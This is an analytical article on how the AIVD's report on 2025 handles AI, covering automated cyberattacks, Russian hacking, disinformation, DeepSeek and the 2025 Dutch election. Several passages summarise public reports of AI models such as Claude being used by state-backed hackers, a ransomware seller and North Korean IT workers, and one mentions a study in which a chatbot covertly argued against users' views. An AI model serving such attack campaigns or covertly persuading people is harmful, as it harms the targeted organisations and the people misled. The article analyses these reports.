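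In the same letter they cited the AIVD and RDI's expectation that AI would transform cybersecurity, and argued that AI needed a broader approach than cyber diplomacy alone. They were working on an international AI strategy, which Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues (2024) had requested in an amended version of the motion. The cabinet sent that strategy to parliament on 3 July 2026, according to Security Management's *Kabinet presenteert internationale AI-strategie*. In the strategy, AI is partly a means of strengthening Dutch security, for example through better cyber resilience and defence innovation.

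## The report on 2025

The AIVD returned to AI in its report on 2025, with six passages in the chapters on technology, cyber threats, Russia and China. Most are a single sentence. The service now connects AI with cyberattacks and disinformation, which it did not do in the report on 2024. But the passage on Russian hackers is the only one where it states that attackers from a particular country already use AI.

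### AI for attackers and defenders

In an overview of technology, the AIVD writes that generative AI makes it possible to automate a growing share of a cyberattack with limited technical knowledge, and so to attack faster and on a larger scale (p. 14). An intruder has to find a weak spot, get in, reach the systems that matter and copy the data. Someone who cannot program will get stuck at several of these steps, and a model that writes and runs code could help them through. A skilled team could use the same model to attack many more targets with the same number of people.

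The Netherlands will face more attackers if AI mainly lowers the skill needed for an attack, and more frequent attacks from the states that already attack it if AI mainly saves labour. The AIVD does not indicate which it expects.

The service writes that generative AI can also automate a growing share of the defence (p. 15). It does not judge whether attackers or defenders gain more. In the cyber chapter it calls the contest unequal, but because Dutch organisations have to hold off states that operate under different legal rules (p. 35), which would be true without AI.

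The cyber chapter contains the report's firmest general statement about AI. The AIVD writes that more and more attackers use automation, for instance to search systems for weaknesses or to attack several targets at once, and that AI considerably speeds up the development of new means and methods of attack (p. 35). It describes this as already happening but names no attacker, tool or incident. The remark about automation is also limited evidence about AI, because a simple script that tries one known flaw on thousands of servers is automation too.

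Attackers also used more zero days in 2025 and exploited them ever faster (p. 36). That summer they broke in through unknown weaknesses in Citrix NetScaler, which many organisations use to let staff work from home. One victim was the Public Prosecution Service, whose daily work suffered. AI can search code for flaws, which could help explain both trends, but the AIVD does not offer that explanation.

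Its advice to organisations has little to do with AI either. According to the NCTV's national cybersecurity assessment for 2025, which the AIVD contributed to and quotes, many incidents happen because organisations neglect "basic digital hygiene", so an average organisation should start with the basics (p. 35). This advice is sensible if AI mostly helps attackers do familiar things faster, but it helps less against zero days, for which no security update exists yet.

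### Russian hackers

According to the AIVD and the MIVD, Russia's capacity for cyberattacks is growing. The AIVD writes that Russian cyber actors can attack at a high tempo, partly because they can automate some of the work, "also by means of AI" (p. 40). The term covers groups tied directly to the intelligence services and pro-Russian attackers who are further from the state but have its support. The AIVD does not say which of them use AI.

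The sentence is best read as a claim that Russian hackers already use AI, although the Dutch verb is again *kunnen* (can). The AIVD is explaining a pace that the hackers already reach, and AI could not contribute to that pace unless they used it. The sentence does not specify which steps they automate with AI, or how much slower they would be without it.

The AIVD describes two Russian operations without mentioning AI. In one, a group that the services call LAUNDRY BEAR stole the work contact details of Dutch police staff. In the other, hackers tried to get into the Signal and WhatsApp accounts of dignitaries, soldiers and civil servants around the world, and got into those of several Dutch government employees (pp. 40–41).

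#### The MIVD's version

The MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026) came out on 21 April 2026, two days before the AIVD's report, and contains almost the same sentence on Russia and AI (p. 12). The two services investigate Russia together, so this is not independent confirmation. The MIVD adds that the number of different Russian cyber actors is rising, but gives no further detail on AI.

The AIVD and the MIVD sometimes word things differently, but their reports show no such difference on AI. Both describe a minor who mapped the computer networks of embassies in The Hague. The AIVD says the client was a hacker group with Russian state support (p. 42), while the MIVD calls it a self-declared pro-Russian "hacktivist" group (p. 10).

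Elsewhere the MIVD is more concerned with AI in war. It writes that a new arms race will be harder to restrain than the one in the Cold War, partly because of the possible effects of AI and quantum computing on nuclear decision-making (p. 8). It also lists AI among the "military trump cards" that China is prioritizing (p. 17). The MIVD is also more open about its own use of AI, reporting that it is setting up its first internal applications (p. 38). The AIVD writes only that it wants to adopt relevant technologies early and has created a Chief Science & Technology Office to steer this (p. 15).

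### Fake chatbots and phone calls

Two methods in the cyber chapter seem at first to involve AI. In 2025 state actors repeatedly posed as an employee or a chatbot of a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Signal. They told the target to log in again and enter a code, which gave them access to the account. They also used voice phishing, in which an attacker builds up contact with someone, sometimes for months, then phones them and sends a link that lets the attacker take over the account (p. 37).

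The AIVD does not describe either method as using AI, and neither requires it. A person can type a fake support chatbot's messages, or a script can send fixed text. A caller does not need a cloned voice if the target is not expecting a particular person. Attackers may well have used AI to write messages or keep up months of conversation, but counting these cases as AI attacks would be a guess.

### The cyber claims and public evidence

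AI companies have published more detail on this than the AIVD. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions. The attackers got into a small number of the organisations. Claude also produced false results, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers still had to check its output.

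This supports what the AIVD writes about automation and makes its wording look cautious, because in April 2026 the service described as a possibility what Anthropic had reported as a real campaign five months earlier. The case is weaker support for the point about limited technical knowledge, since a state-backed group that can organise such a campaign is unlikely to lack that knowledge. A better example, from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), is a criminal who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and apparently could not have written it without Claude.

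Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that hackers from Russian military intelligence had targeted Ukraine with malware that requested commands from a language model while it ran. This supports the AIVD's claim that Russian hackers use AI, but it does not show that AI made their attacks faster, and it concerns Ukraine, not the Netherlands.

None of this evidence covers what hackers do with models on their own computers, because Anthropic can see only how people use its own models. The company also has a commercial interest in appearing both powerful and careful. Still, its accounts describe what attackers did, while the AIVD makes only general statements.

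The best-documented of these campaigns involved China, but the AIVD does not mention AI in its pages on Chinese hacking (pp. 46–48). It writes that the Netherlands and its allies probably detect and stop only a small part of Chinese cyberattacks in time, so Chinese hackers may well be using AI without being detected.

North Korea is a similar case. The AIVD observed several attacks on Dutch companies and people by North Korean IT workers, or with their help, mostly to steal cryptocurrency (p. 38). It does not mention AI there, although Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that North Korean IT workers used Claude to get and keep jobs at foreign companies.

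### Disinformation

Russia continued its digital disinformation campaigns against European countries in 2025, and the AIVD writes that the increasing use of AI can help Russia improve the quality and scale of these campaigns (p. 44). The AIVD seems to assume that AI use is growing, but does not say who is using it. It describes the benefit to Russia only as a possibility and gives no example from 2025, though a year earlier it had helped disrupt a Russian campaign that used AI-generated profiles on X.

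The part of the claim about scale is easier to accept, because generative AI makes posts so cheap to produce. There is now good research on the separate question of whether those posts would change anyone's mind. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

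But this depends heavily on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against the users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

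Neither study tested a Russian campaign, and a fake profile on social media is different from a chatbot that someone has chosen to talk to. The results suggest that the danger depends on whether a campaign can draw people into a real exchange. Producing more or better posts may achieve little if people scroll past them. The AIVD claims only that AI can improve quality and scale, which is compatible with both studies but does not imply that Dutch opinion will shift.

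Russia may be trying to influence its own population rather than the Dutch. According to the AIVD, it often uses events in the Netherlands for messages to a domestic audience (p. 44). State media, for example, exaggerate the size and importance of demonstrations so that Russians believe many people in the West oppose military support for Ukraine. AI-made images could serve that purpose even if no one in the Netherlands saw them.

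### DeepSeek and the competition for technology

In the chapter on China, the AIVD presents AI as a technology that the country has mastered. It writes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI program, surprised the world by competing with the most advanced Western programs even though its makers worked with less advanced chips (p. 46). The AIVD uses DeepSeek as an example of how China can achieve remarkable things even in fields where it is behind on a key component.

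The DeepSeek example appears in a passage about how China obtains sensitive knowledge. China attracts Western researchers and sends its own students and researchers to the West, and it can pressure Chinese researchers to share what they learn there. The AIVD does not claim that DeepSeek was a product of these methods, though a reader could infer it from the context. It also does not mention any Dutch contribution to the program.

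The more direct Dutch interest is probably in chips. The AIVD names semiconductors and quantum technology as examples of the Dutch expertise that foreign states want (p. 60). DeepSeek's success suggests that withholding the best chips from China does not stop it from building strong AI, though it may still make this slower or more expensive. The AIVD does not discuss what this means for Dutch export controls.

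### The election of October 2025

The Netherlands elected a new House of Representatives on 29 October 2025. The AIVD writes that it produced threat analyses on national politicians and on the election (p. 59). As in 2023, these analyses were part of its work on protecting people and events. In the chapter on left-wing extremism, it adds that anti-fascist groups were remarkably quiet around the election, apart from a few small actions, and that animal rights extremists made some threats against politicians (p. 30).

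The AIVD does not mention AI or deepfakes in connection with the election. After the March 2021 election it said whether it had seen a foreign attempt to influence the result, but it does not do so this time. It briefed members of the House and Dutch members of the European Parliament on covert Russian influence (p. 44), but does not link those briefings to the campaign.

AI did play a part in the campaign. Two members of parliament for the PVV, the far-right party of Geert Wilders, were behind a Facebook page that posted AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. Wilders apologised to Timmermans shortly before the vote. That month the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned voters not to rely on AI chatbots for voting advice. It had tested four and found that they often put either the PVV or GroenLinks–PvdA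 first, whatever the user's views.

#### Why the AIVD may have left this out

These cases probably fall outside the AIVD's task. The AIVD defines state interference as activity that undermines the democratic legal order and that a foreign government carries out or orders (p. 33). Dutch politicians made the images of Timmermans. The chatbots gave poor advice, but the data protection authority did not report that anyone had rigged them to favour a party.

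The AIVD investigates domestic threats, and it lists the deliberate spreading of disinformation among the non-violent methods of extremists (p. 20). But its definition of extremism requires a willingness, for ideological reasons, to undermine the democratic legal order. A misleading image of an opponent does not normally meet that definition. There is also good reason to keep the threshold high, because a secret service that investigated ordinary campaign material could itself threaten free elections. Timmermans could go to the police, and the data protection authority could deal with the chatbots.

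This would change if a foreign government had made the images or paid to spread them. Readers therefore cannot learn from the AIVD's report how much AI-made material circulated during the campaign. At most, the AIVD could have reported whether it had found a foreign state behind any of that material, but it did not do so.

### Press and parliament

DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands faces more threats, at home and abroad* (2026), published the same day as the report, covers Russian hacking, Chinese espionage, jihadists, anti-government extremists and the far right, but does not mention AI. This is only one article and may not represent the press as a whole. The omission is understandable, because the foreword by the AIVD's director-general, Simone Smit, does not mention AI either.

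Members of parliament asked about AI when they discussed the MIVD's report. The *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) of the defence committee (Vaste commissie voor Defensie) records written questions from the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the liberal party D66, dated 19 June 2026, and the answers to them. The defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, answered ten days later, according to the covering letter, *Beantwoording Schriftelijk Overleg over de Militaire Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdienst* (2026).

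The CDA wrote that "actors" automate their cyberattacks with AI, making them faster and more advanced. This claim was broader than the MIVD's sentence about the tempo of Russian actors. The party asked how the MIVD would defend itself and what the threat meant for society.

The minister replied that attackers can use AI to find weaknesses, develop code, personalise phishing and process large amounts of data, while defenders can use it to spot unusual network traffic, check systems and respond to incidents. The minister named three lines of defence: good security for the ministry's own systems, ways to hamper an opponent's AI ("counter-AI"), and intelligence on the AI capabilities of states with an offensive cyber programme. The minister gave no specific case and did not explain how Russian hackers use AI. For the effects on society, the minister referred to separate answers about reports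 that unauthorised people had apparently gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model.

D66 asked how the MIVD uses AI itself and how people stay in control. According to the record of the Vaste commissie voor Defensie, the MIVD uses AI to recognise patterns, decide what to look at first, translate, process documents and search large amounts of data. The minister called AI an aid that never replaces human judgement, and acknowledged that models become outdated, that interpretation can be biased and that staff need continual training.
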